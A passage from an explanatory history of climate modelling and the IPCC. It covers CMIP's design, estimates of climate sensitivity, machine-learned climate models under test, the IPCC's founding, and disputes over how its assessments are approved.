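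All other experiments are optional. Specialists in a subject such as clouds, ice sheets or past climates design their own experiments and invite the modelling groups to run them. CMIP6 approved such a project only if at least eight groups promised to take part, and it ended up with 22 projects. CMIP7 works with 40, which set their own timetables.

Developing a common file format took years of tedious work. By 1997 the archives held tens of thousands of files, and each center used its own names and layouts, so an analyst had to write new code for nearly every model. Volunteers agreed on conventions for describing climate data, and CMIP adopted them in its third phase. Since then each quantity has had a fixed name ("pr" is always precipitation) and each file has held only one quantity. PCMDI wrote software to help modeling groups convert their output. In CMIP7, a group must document its model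 in a standard form and its files must pass automatic checks before it can publish them.

CMIP3 was also the first phase to open its whole archive to any student or researcher. Before that, scientists had to register a project to get the data. About 30 linked data centers now store and distribute the files.

Open data let many people who had never built a climate model study one, with mixed results. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues examined 280 papers based on CMIP5. In 98 of them, the researchers tried to interpret the models' behavior, but none examined in detail the parameterizations that produced the results. CMIP is therefore better for finding disagreements than for explaining them. The permanent July experiment, by contrast, had revealed a cause because its designers built it around one question.

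### The IPCC's calendar

CMIP and the IPCC are separate organizations. When scientists began planning CMIP6 in 2013, they didn't know whether there would be a sixth IPCC report. In practice, though, the two are closely tied. The organizers planned CMIP3 early enough for its results to appear in the IPCC's 2007 report, and four of the seven figures in that report's Summary for Policymakers came from CMIP.

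The IPCC's schedule gives modelers a deadline they don't control. In May 2026 governments still had not agreed when the next IPCC reports would come out. The new archive opened to CMIP7 data on June 4 instead of May 11 as planned, according to CMIP IPO's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026), a log kept by the project's international office. By mid-November researchers were presenting first results at a seminar announced in EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026). CLIVAR, the WCRP's ocean and climate project, has scheduled a three-day workshop on the new runs for January 2027, to get papers written before an IPCC deadline on March 15.

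### Measuring a model's climate sensitivity

The quadrupling experiment gives a quick estimate of a model's climate sensitivity. A modeling group runs the model with carbon dioxide at its 1850 level until the climate is steady, then quadruples it all at once. At first the simulated planet takes in much more heat than it loses. As it warms, it loses more heat and the imbalance shrinks.

Each simulated year gives one point on a graph of the heat imbalance, in watts per square meter, against the warming so far, in degrees. The points lie close to a straight line. For a fairly typical model it might be:

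imbalance = 7.6 − 1.2 × warming

The 7.6 is the extra heating before the planet has warmed at all. The 1.2 is the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming, after all the feedbacks. When it has warmed by 2 degrees the imbalance is 5.2 watts, and at 4 degrees it is 2.8. The warming stops when the imbalance reaches zero:

7.6 ÷ 1.2 = 6.3 degrees

A quadrupling of carbon dioxide is two doublings, and each doubling adds about the same amount of heating, so half of 6.3 degrees gives a climate sensitivity of about 3.2 degrees.

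This is the same division Charney's panel used, except both numbers now come from a single run. Modelers quadruple carbon dioxide because the effect of a larger change is easier to distinguish from the model's random weather. They extend the line instead of waiting for the imbalance to disappear because the deep ocean would take thousands of simulated years to finish warming.

But in most models the line flattens as the slower parts of the ocean warm up, so the early years give too low an estimate. Suppose the slope in the example changes from 1.2 to 0.8 once the planet has warmed by 4.5 degrees. The imbalance at that point is 2.2 watts, and removing it takes another 2.2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.75 degrees of warming. The total becomes 7.25 degrees and the sensitivity about 3.6. Earlier phases provided only 150 years of this run. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison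 Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, recommend 300 years to get a more reliable figure.

### Why thirty models are not thirty votes

The climate scientist Reto Knutti used the term "model democracy" for averaging the dozens of models in one archive and treating their agreement as proof. This would make sense if the models were developed separately and their errors were unrelated, because the errors would then mostly cancel.

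The models are not separate, since modelers have borrowed code from one another from the start. In 2013 Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman drew a family tree of the models, grouping them by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. Models from the same laboratory usually ended up close together, as did models from different laboratories that shared an atmosphere component. GFDL describes three models it was preparing for the IPCC's fifth report that all used the same land and sea ice components, and two of them also had the same atmosphere. GFDL did this deliberately, to see what difference a new ocean made, but an analyst would be wrong to treat the three models' results as independent.

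A simple formula shows how much this matters. If every pair of models has errors with the same correlation, then:

independent models = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × correlation)

For 30 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.3:

30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.3) = 30 ÷ 9.7 = 3.1

So the 30 models carry about as much information as three independent ones. Adding another 30 of the same kind raises that number only to 3.2, because averaging can't remove an error that the models share. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the real value depends on the variable, such as temperature or rainfall.

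Any group that can run the experiments may join, so nobody chose the models to cover the range of what might happen. The spread between their results may be narrower than the true uncertainty, and nobody knows by how much.

Averages can also mislead by making a change look too small. Many models predict that dry regions in the subtropics will get drier, but in slightly different places, so the average shows much weaker drying than almost any of the models do.

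In 2017 Knutti and colleagues proposed giving more weight to models that match observations well and less to near-copies of other models. Some scientists object that matching observations is a weak test. Modelers adjust uncertain settings, such as how fast ice crystals fall, until the model's heat balance looks right, and a model can match observations because two errors cancel. Scientists still disagree about how often to use such weights, but CMIP6 soon made a plain average of all the models hard to defend.

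### The models that warmed too fast

In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues used the quadrupling experiment to estimate the climate sensitivity of 27 CMIP6 models. The values ran from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees, and ten were above 4.5, the top of the range that scientists had accepted since 1979. Most of the increase over earlier models came from low clouds outside the tropics, which shrank or became less reflective as the simulated planet warmed.

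This could have meant that the planet was more sensitive than scientists had thought, so other researchers tested the models against the past. Many of the high-sensitivity models simulated faster warming since about 1980 than had actually occurred. When scientists used one of them, from NCAR, to simulate the last ice age, the simulated climate was far colder than the geological evidence allows.

The IPCC's 2021 report kept the models that warmed too fast but reduced their influence. Its main projections of global temperature combined the model results with observed warming and a separate estimate of climate sensitivity, instead of using the plain average of the models. This pulled the projections below those of the fastest models. Many of the report's regional maps showed what each model predicted at a given level of warming, such as 2 degrees, regardless of when the model reached it. A model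 that warms too fast can still be useful for such maps. But the fast models stayed in the archive, and researchers who simply averaged everything in it could overestimate future warming.

If natural fluctuations have held surface temperatures down, as Gyuleva and colleagues argued in 2026, the check against recent warming makes fast-warming models look somewhat less accurate than they are. The ice age test does not have this problem.

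### The cost to the modeling groups

Modelers have complained for years that CMIP takes up time and computing they need for other research. For the 2007 IPCC report, GFDL used the equivalent of half a year of its supercomputing. CMIP5 delayed other work at the modeling centers, and CMIP6's organizers asked for 2,062 output quantities across its experiments. Dunne and colleagues, several of whom help run CMIP, concede that modelers carry most of the burden while the scientists who analyze the data get much of the credit. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues add that the pressure to have a new GCM ready for each phase has drawn effort away from simpler models, which are often easier to understand.

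The organizers reply that almost all of it is voluntary. Modeling groups usually run the compulsory experiments anyway when they develop a model, and CMIP would end if the groups no longer thought it worthwhile. For CMIP7 the organizers also made a short list, called the Assessment Fast Track, of the optional experiments the IPCC needs most, so that the rest can wait. One respondent in the *Fast Track v1 survey analysis ANONYMISED* had urged them to keep the number of simulated years to the minimum.

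This answers only part of the complaint. The compulsory set of experiments has grown to about 1,150 simulated years at the recommended lengths. Skipping the optional runs is also hard, because a group that does so may be missing from the next IPCC report. Some scientists would rather hand the routine projections to a permanent service, much as weather offices took over forecasting from researchers. Dunne and colleagues reply that no country or international body yet has the models and equipment for this.

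### Machine-learned models take the tests

Some newer models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of motion, and they can run hundreds of times faster. In 2026, the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) put eight of these models, from six groups including Google and the Allen Institute for AI, through a version of the 1989 AMIP test (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, *AIMIP Phase 1*, 2026). The organizers used CMIP7's file format so that climate scientists could study the results with the tools they already had.

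The models trained on the weather of 1979 to 2014. They then simulated 1979 to 2024 from the observed sea surface temperatures, so the last ten years tested them on a period they had not trained on. The organizers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input, because it rises so steadily that a model can infer the year from it and memorize when each large El Niño happened.

Henn and colleagues found that the models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional GFDL model, though some warmed too little. The next test, much like the one that exposed the cloud problem in the 1980s, made the oceans 2 and 4 degrees warmer. The models' results diverged because their training had included nothing similar.

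Even a good match with the past can be misleading. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) compared models' warming over land between 1981 and 2014 with the observed 0.96 degrees. The conventional models gave 0.63 to 1.06 degrees, while the machine-learned ones ranged from 0.28 degrees of cooling to 1.18 of warming. Most of the machine-learned models also correctly showed the stratosphere cooling, although they had no information about the carbon dioxide and ozone that caused it. They had probably learned that the stratosphere cools when the sea warms, because the two happened together in the training years, even though the warming sea did not cause the cooling.

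Baxter and colleagues also tested a related model that does use carbon dioxide. When they held carbon dioxide constant and let the oceans warm as observed, the model produced no warming over land. In a similar experiment, conventional models still produced about two thirds of their land warming, because warmer oceans also heat the land. The machine-learned model had got the total warming right, but it wrongly attributed the oceans' contribution to carbon dioxide.

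An earlier attempt at the quadrupling experiment also went badly. The model in *ACE2-SOM* (2024) handled a gradual rise in carbon dioxide, apart from jumps in the stratosphere. After a sudden quadrupling, however, it warmed unrealistically fast and failed to conserve energy, so a straight line fitted to its results would mean little. In *AI and climate modeling update* (November 2026), the climate modeler Gavin Schmidt wrote that none of these systems was a real climate model yet.

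Machine-learned models might eventually provide more independent results, since most of them share no code with the older models. But the eight in AIMIP were all trained on the same reconstruction of past weather, which a European center made by feeding observations into its own forecasting model. Any errors in that reconstruction could affect all eight.

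## How the IPCC was founded, 1985 to 1990

In the 1980s, while modelers were working out why their results differed, other scientists tried to get governments to act on the results the models had in common. In October 1985, 89 people met in Villach, Austria, at the invitation of the WMO, ICSU and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Within five years governments had set up a permanent panel on climate change and approved its first report.

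### The Villach conference

The participants came from 29 countries. Many worked for governments, but they attended as individuals, and the organizers asked them to set aside their countries' policies. Their main background document was an assessment that Bert Bolin had led since 1982. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, reports that they spent a day on the science and that the chairman, James Bruce of Canada, remembered very little dissent.

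They concluded that methane, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans) and other trace gases were together almost as important as carbon dioxide. Bolin's assessment projected that carbon dioxide alone would double between 2050 and 2100. With the other gases included, the equivalent of a doubling could come as early as 2030. The conference participants kept the Charney panel's range for eventual warming and expected the sea to rise by 20 to 140 centimeters. They warned that people planning dams, farms and coastal defenses could no longer assume that the future climate would be like the past climate. They also asked the conference's three sponsors to set up a small task force, which could start work on a treaty if necessary.

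Little of this science was new. The US Academy's 1983 report had already drawn attention to the other gases. In 1980 the same three organizations had held a conference in Villach, where participants thought it too early to plan limits on carbon dioxide. The 1985 participants gave much bolder advice on similar evidence, and Franz offers several reasons. They did not have to answer to a government. A large change by 2030 would come within their own lifetimes or their children's. Some were engineers and biologists who were new to the subject and alarmed by what it meant for their work. Governments had also adopted the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer in March 1985, so a global environmental treaty now seemed possible. Thomas Malone, who had helped start GARP, had advised Congress in 1984 to show "caution not panic." At Villach the next year, he said he had changed his mind and that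 it was time to begin drafting a climate treaty.

Some participants thought the conference mattered because it widened the problem from carbon dioxide to other greenhouse gases. Franz doubts this, arguing that if the other gases had changed the debate, cattle ranchers and rice farmers should have joined it, since their work releases methane. They did not, and the debate stayed on fossil fuels. The other gases mattered mainly because they meant the danger would arrive sooner.

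The organizers did little to publicize the conclusions, but officials from the US Department of Energy went home and complained loudly about them, which got them noticed in Washington. A UN commission chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway based the discussion of climate in its 1987 report, *Our Common Future*, almost entirely on Villach. The report went through six printings that year. In *Setting the stage*, a chapter of his history of climate politics, Bolin (2007) begins the story of the IPCC with the report's arrival at the UN General Assembly.

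### The advisory group

The three sponsors created the task force in July 1986 and called it the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Each chose two of its six members, who included Bolin and the modeler Syukuro Manabe. Bolin later told Shardul Agrawala, who published two articles on the IPCC's origins in 1998, that the group had "no money and no muscle." The working paper behind those articles, Agrawala (1997), *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, finds that the group did not have to report to any government, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies. One observer compared the members to private consultants for the heads of the three organizations.

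One member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in 1987, in Villach, Austria, and Bellagio, Italy. The participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1 degrees per decade, based mainly on how fast tree species can migrate. They calculated that this could require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to two thirds. Agrawala objects that the evidence for a single worldwide limit was weak, and that scientists had no special authority to decide how much warming people should tolerate.

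Governments distrusted the advisory group because it was so small and they had no say in it. A UNEP official told Franz that governments wanted a body that included their own scientists. Their complaint was partly self-interested but also fair, since they would have to carry out whatever energy policies followed from the group's advice.

### Why the new body was intergovernmental

UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just helped bring about the ozone convention and wanted one for climate. He wrote to US Secretary of State George Shultz, urging the United States to act. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (Hecht and Tirpak, 1995) describes how his letter divided the American agencies. Hecht and Tirpak were both officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which took one side in the dispute.

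Most agencies opposed negotiating a treaty, and senior officials thought the evidence too contradictory to justify expensive policies. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not written it. Agrawala suspects that rivalry played a part, since the department had its own assessment, which competed for the same scientists. The EPA and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but suggested that governments first assess the science together.

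Everyone could accept that last suggestion. Some agencies saw an assessment as a way to "buy time," according to Hecht and Tirpak, while others hoped it would build agreement, as the ozone assessments had. The United States took the idea to the WMO, whose executive council called for an "intergovernmental mechanism" in June 1987. The Toronto conference on the atmosphere, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* presents as the call to action, took place a year later. It may have increased interest in the panel, but it can't have caused the decision to create one.

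The WMO and UNEP became joint sponsors of the IPCC. Agrawala reports that both the WMO and the United States wanted to keep Tolba from dominating climate policy as he had dominated ozone policy. ICSU dropped out, partly because it was a non-governmental body. The Swedish meteorologist Bo Döös, who had worked with the intergovernmental panel for GARP's global experiment, proposed a climate panel modeled on it.

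Historians still disagree about what governments wanted from this design. A bibliography on climate governance from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy includes the view that governments created the IPCC to "reassert governmental control" over the science. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter on the panel's beginnings, gives some evidence for this view. The United States chaired the IPCC's group on policy responses and reportedly used the position to argue that its own efforts were working and that further action was not urgent.

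Bolin gave a different reason when the climatologist Stephen Schneider asked him whether another assessment was worth the trouble. He said that many countries "simply don't trust assessments" in which their own scientists and policymakers had no part. A government would also find it harder to disown the conclusions later if it had approved them and helped choose the authors.

Both accounts are probably right about different people. The wish for control explains much of the American proposal, while Bolin's argument better explains why countries with little climate research of their own later joined. Some officials may have hoped a study would postpone a treaty, but Hecht and Tirpak write that the panel's first scientific report set off the treaty negotiations.

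### The summer and autumn of 1988

In 1988 the US upper Midwest had its worst drought in 50 years. That June, James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee he was 99 percent certain that the unusual warmth of the 1980s was not due to chance, and he attributed it to greenhouse gases. Days later 341 delegates from 46 countries met in Toronto, where the organizers had to add press rooms for all the reporters.

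The Toronto conference called for cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 20 percent from 1988 levels by 2005. This target had little basis in climate science. The conference's energy group thought better efficiency could provide half of the cut and cleaner energy sources the other half. Some participants remembered 20 percent as a compromise between the much larger cut implied by the scientists' background paper and some countries' wish to do almost nothing. The target was not binding, but environmental groups used it as a benchmark for years.

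The IPCC first met in Geneva from November 9 to 11. According to the IPCC's report of its first session, James Bruce, the chairman at Villach and by then a senior WMO official, opened the meeting. The delegates elected Bolin chairman and accepted Tolba's suggestion of three working groups. On December 6 the General Assembly endorsed the panel without a vote, in *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988). The resolution, which Malta had proposed, also asked for ideas on what a climate treaty might contain.

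| Working group | Subject | Lead country | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The science of climate change | United Kingdom | John Houghton, meteorologist |
| II | Effects on nature and society | Soviet Union | Yuri Izrael, a veteran of the WMO |
| III | Possible responses | United States | Fred Bernthal, State Department official |

Governments had agreed beforehand which countries would lead the working groups. The American science agencies wanted the United States to lead Working Group I, but the State Department and the EPA preferred the group on responses and got their way.

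The panel assessed climate impacts and responses as well as physical science, although its conclusions would be firmest on the physical science. Agrawala attributes this broad scope partly to N. Sundararaman, the panel's first secretary, who had worked in the early 1970s on a US study of how high-flying aircraft might affect the climate. That study also covered science, impacts and responses together. A broad assessment could show how uncertainty in one subject affected another, but weak economic estimates might damage the credibility of the physics.

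### The first assessment

The panel approved its first assessment in August 1990 in Sundsvall, Sweden, 21 months after its first meeting. It worked that fast partly because it had no formal rules yet for reviewing drafts, and partly because the Villach conference and the national academies had already covered much of the science.

In its policymaker summary in the IPCC's *Climate Change* (1992), Working Group I projected that if emissions kept growing as usual, the world would warm by about 0.3 degrees per decade, faster than at any time in the past 10,000 years. It calculated that keeping carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60 percent, but it did not recommend a target.

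The group also did not attribute the warming so far to people. The world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6 degrees over the previous century, which fitted the models but could also have been natural variation. The group thought scientists would probably need another decade or more to detect the human effect beyond doubt. This was much more cautious than Hansen's testimony.

Hecht and Tirpak call the scientific report first-rate and the other two uneven. The report on impacts was mostly a collection of existing studies, and countries' views differed too much for them to agree on policy. Agrawala also considers the science summary by far the most influential of the three. But Soviet delegates were unhappy with it. Their leading climatologist, Mikhail Budyko, believed that warming would improve harvests and that cutting emissions "would be a crime against humanity."

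In December 1990 the General Assembly set up a separate committee to negotiate a treaty, leaving the IPCC to assess the science. Brazil, Mexico and some other developing countries had taken little part in the first assessment and distrusted the IPCC, so they wanted a political body to run the talks. Working Group III had already sketched elements of a treaty, which saved the negotiators some work, and Bolin spoke at each of their sessions.

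In June 1992, 154 countries signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro. It aimed to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. It had no binding emissions targets because the United States refused to accept any.

Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired most of the talks, told Agrawala that the convention would not have been possible without the IPCC. He thought the panel had taught officials enough about the problem to make them willing to negotiate. Ripert had chaired one of the panel's committees, though Agrawala treats him as a witness with no stake in it. Hecht and Tirpak's account suggests a more limited role, in which the assessment helped start the talks but arguments over the cost of cutting emissions and aid for poorer countries then largely determined what the treaty contained.

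### The ozone assessments as an alternative

Governments could have modeled the IPCC on the ozone assessments of the 1980s. CFCs break down the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation, and groups of scientists assessed the damage. These assessments had fewer participants and far fewer rules than the IPCC, and governments had little part in them.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, tied later assessments to decisions. Article 6 requires the treaty's members to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports from expert panels. The technology panel included engineers from companies that made or used CFCs, who knew which substitutes worked and how soon factories could switch. When evidence showed that ozone damage was worse than expected, governments already had a treaty they could tighten, and in 1990 they agreed to phase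 CFCs out.

Agrawala doubts that this would have worked for climate. Modern economies depend far more on fossil fuels and farming than they did on CFCs, so governments were bound to want a say in the assessment. The ozone treaty also moved quickly because the United States supported it and the main industries had stopped opposing it. Peter Usher, who represented UNEP in the ozone talks, said that politics "caught up with ozone," while climate change "was born in politics."

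This explains well why governments insisted on taking part, but it is a weaker argument against a technology panel like the one for ozone. Engineers from power companies could have assessed ways to cut emissions without approving the climate science. They would have had a conflict of interest, but so did the CFC makers.

### Haas and the "epistemic community"

The political scientist Peter Haas offers a general account of how scientists influence treaties. He uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. When officials are unsure what to do, they turn to such experts, who may persuade several governments at once. Haas developed the idea in a study of efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, where like-minded scientists had gained influence inside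 national governments. Bolin, Goodman and their colleagues at Villach fit the description fairly well.

One objection is that agreement about the science does not settle what governments should do. The EPA and the US Academy's committee relied on much the same science, but in 1983 the EPA warned of a possible catastrophe, while the committee advised waiting. Franz notes that two scholars of the ozone treaty, Edward Parson and Karen Litfin, also doubt that scientific consensus reliably predicts whether countries will cooperate.

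Haas could reply that his definition includes shared values, which the two American groups lacked. Shared values help explain why the scientists at Villach agreed on their recommendations, but not why governments without those values would listen. The United States, at least, responded by proposing a panel on which it would have a seat.

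## How an IPCC assessment is written, approved and disputed

Governments influence an IPCC report most at the start and end of the process, and scientists write it in between. The 2021 volume on physical science, Working Group I's part of the sixth assessment, shows how this works.

### One report from outline to approval

Work began in May 2017, when experts met in Addis Ababa to draft an outline, which governments approved that September. The experts at this stage come from the working groups' leadership and from governments' nominees, according to *Order of scientific assessment*, a book chapter on how the IPCC writes its reports. Governments can therefore influence which questions a report covers before writing begins.

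Governments and observer organizations then nominated authors, and the elected scientists who lead the working groups chose among them. The IPCC lists 234 experts from 64 countries. Of these, 31 coordinated the chapters, 167 were lead authors and 36 were review editors, who check that the authors properly consider the comments they receive. The IPCC does not pay them.

| Stage | Dates | Who took part |
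|---|---|---|
| Nomination | September 15 – October 27, 2017 | Governments, observers, IPCC leaders |
| Selection | January 29–30, 2018 | Leaders of the three working groups |
| Review of first draft | April 29 – June 23, 2019 | Experts (23,462 comments) |
| Review of second draft | March 2 – June 5, 2020 | Experts and governments (51,387 comments) |
| Final review | May 4 – June 20, 2021 | Governments (3,158 comments) |
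| Approval | July 26 – August 6, 2021 | Governments, with the authors present |

The authors assessed more than 14,000 studies, according to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*. They could use a paper only if a journal had accepted it by a set date. Any interested expert could comment on the first draft. Three rounds of review produced 78,007 comments, almost 400 for each of the 198 chapter authors, and the authors had to answer them in writing. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies with the final report, so outsiders can see what the authors rejected and why (IPCC, 2024). The authors' own survey, *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), has sections on the growing workload and on colleagues who dropped out.

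Governments then approved the Summary for Policymakers. It condenses about 3,000 pages into about 40, according to EAERE, a European association of environmental economists that sent two observers. About 300 delegates negotiated for eleven days, online because of the pandemic (IISD's *IPCC assessment of climate change science finds many changes are irreversible*).

In an approval session, a chair puts one sentence at a time on a screen. Delegates propose changes, and the authors tell them whether the chapters support the new wording. The authors can resist a change that the evidence does not support. If the delegates can't agree, a smaller group works out a compromise elsewhere and brings it back. The chair moves on only when nobody objects, so any government can hold up a sentence it dislikes. Governments accept the chapters themselves as a whole, not sentence by sentence.

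### Confidence and likelihood

The authors express uncertainty in two ways. Likelihood is a probability, and each term has a fixed meaning:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |

Confidence is a judgment of how good the evidence is and how well it agrees, given on five levels from very low to very high, with no number attached.

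The 2021 summary uses both likelihood and confidence terms when it gives the very likely range for climate sensitivity as "between 2°C (high confidence) and 5°C (medium confidence)." "Very likely" means an assessed chance of at least 90 percent that the true value lies in that range. The confidence levels describe the two ends separately. The evidence against a value below 2°C was stronger than the evidence against one above 5°C, which is consistent with the long-standing difficulty of ruling out high values. The summary also gives a narrower "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C, which has at least a two-in-three chance of containing the true value.

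Many readers misunderstand these words. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologists Budescu, Broomell and Por asked volunteers to estimate the probabilities expressed in sentences from an IPCC report. For "very likely," people typically gave numbers well below 90 percent, even when they could look up the definitions. Their estimates were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the sentence itself included the number.

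### The 1995 sentence and the attack on Ben Santer

The IPCC had no common scale for these terms in November 1995, when delegates met in Madrid to approve the science summary of the second assessment. The authors wanted to report that people were probably already changing the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and delegates spent hours on one adjective. Bolin suggested "discernible," and the delegates agreed on the sentence "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

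Ben Santer, of the Livermore program that ran the first model comparisons, was the lead author of the chapter behind that sentence. After Madrid he revised the chapter in response to comments from governments and reviewers. He also removed its closing summary, because the other chapters had a summary only at the front. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, attacked these changes in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *A Major Deception on Global Warming*. He pointed to deleted sentences that had expressed doubt about whether humans were causing the warming, and called the episode a "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process." The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for fossil fuel and other companies, made similar charges.

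Santer and about 40 other scientists replied that the IPCC's rules required authors to respond to such comments and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Edwards and Stephen Schneider examined the case in *Self-Governance and Peer Review in Science-for-Policy* (2001) and found that Santer had followed the rules, but that the rules were vague about changes made so late. Schneider had contributed to IPCC reports, but anyone can check this finding against the published procedures. The IPCC added review editors in 1999, which partly addressed the vagueness in the rules.

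The disputed finding has held up well. The IPCC judged it "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013 that people had caused most of the recent warming. In its 2021 summary, it called human influence on the warming "unequivocal."

### The Himalayan glaciers and the review of 2010

In the Asia chapter of its 2007 volume on impacts, the IPCC wrongly said there was a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of meters thick and could not melt that fast. The date came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine interview. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the date stayed in. It did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers, so governments never went over it line by line.

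The IPCC first defended the claim and then withdrew it in January 2010. Two months later, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review how the panel worked. A committee under the economist Harold Shapiro published its report, *Climate Change Assessments*, that August. The committee judged the assessment process successful overall but found the management too weak for the size of the job. It wanted review editors to make sure authors answered serious objections, and it wanted clearer rules for using reports not published in journals.

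Shapiro's committee also criticized the 2007 impacts report for giving "high confidence" to statements so vague that it was hard to imagine evidence that could disprove them. In 2011 the IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors and an executive committee to act between meetings.

One wrong date in a volume of almost a thousand pages is weak evidence about the quality of the rest, but this one passed two rounds of review even though commenters had noticed the problem. Inviting thousands of comments does not prevent such errors if overworked authors dismiss the important ones.

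### Does consensus understate the danger?

The glacier error exaggerated the danger, but some scientists argue that the IPCC usually errs by understating it. Oppenheimer and colleagues warned in 2007 that a consensus can leave out extremes, and their main example was the IPCC's sea-level projections from that year.

In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 9 to 88 centimeters by 2100, and in 2007 it projected 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. The 2007 range left out any future acceleration of the ice flowing from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, but many readers concluded that the worst case had improved. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers accelerating, but no model could yet reproduce this, and the authors could not agree on a number to put in the main table. The text warned that larger rises were possible, but officials planning a sea wall were more likely to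 use the table.

In later reports the IPCC raised the top of its range for sea level rise. In 2013 it projected a rise of up to 98 centimeters by 2100 under high emissions. In 2021 it projected up to about a meter, and added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters because scientists understood ice sheets too poorly. This is close to what Oppenheimer and colleagues had asked for.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues made a broader argument in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013). They compared past predictions with what had happened since and found that scientists had been too low more often than too high, for example on sea level and the loss of Arctic sea ice. They attributed this to a scientific culture in which researchers value restraint and expect more criticism for a false alarm than for a missed danger, and so ask for stronger evidence before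 publishing a dramatic result. The attacks on Santer would have given scientists reason to expect such criticism.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. The IPCC's 1990 projection of 0.3 degrees of warming per decade was too high, mainly because greenhouse gases and other influences added less heating than the IPCC had assumed. The world has warmed by roughly 0.2 degrees per decade since then.

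The evidence for understatement is good for ice and sea level but poor for average temperature. This makes sense, because modelers had well-tested physics for temperature but not for a collapsing ice sheet. When experts have no trusted model, a group that must agree on a number can easily leave out what it understands least, even if that poses the greatest danger.

### Do governments bend the text?

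Scientists left the fast-moving ice out of the sea-level table, but governments have also removed or weakened findings. In Brussels in April 2007, China and Saudi Arabia objected to a sentence in which authors had stated with "very high confidence" that climate change was already affecting many natural systems. Some authors protested angrily, and the delegates settled the argument by dropping the confidence level from the sentence.

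Governments made the largest cuts in Berlin in April 2014, while approving Working Group III's summary on reducing emissions. The draft included charts that sorted countries by income and showed that most of the recent growth in emissions came from the upper-middle-income group, which includes China. Several developing countries objected, and the charts were removed. Governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement at the time, and some feared that a new way of grouping countries would become a basis for new obligations.

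Delegates also shortened the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter behind it, published his complaint to the group's leaders as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). He wrote that governments would agree only to text that made none of them uncomfortable, so delegates deleted almost three quarters of the section. He thought it was a conflict of interest for delegates to approve a description of agreements they were still negotiating, though he did not blame them for doing their jobs.

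The authors disagreed among themselves about the charts. In *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (2014), Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi argued that removing them left policymakers without basic facts. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who also worked on the volume, replied in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014) that no way of grouping countries is neutral. Sorting countries by income and looking at recent growth draws attention to China, while adding up emissions since 1850 draws attention to Europe and the United States. This is a better reason to show several groupings than to show none.

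The charts stayed in the full report, where anyone could find them. Governments cannot rewrite the chapters to suit themselves, so a reader can always compare the summary with the evidence behind it.

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) traces the text of the fifth assessment's summaries through successive drafts. Government review generally made the summaries longer. Several of these researchers had helped run Working Group II, so they were partly judging their own work. De Pryck's *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (2021) gives a less favorable picture of the 2014 summary that combined all three volumes. Delegates could not agree on a box about what counts as "dangerous" climate change, the central phrase of the 1992 climate convention, and the summary appeared without it.

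Governments seem to interfere mostly by deleting material about who caused the problem and who should pay. They have had less effect on the physical science. But no government can easily disown a summary it has approved, which is why Bolin wanted them involved. That benefit may justify the deletions in the science volume. The deletions do more harm in the mitigation volume, because they remove some of the facts that negotiators most need.

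### Six meetings without a schedule

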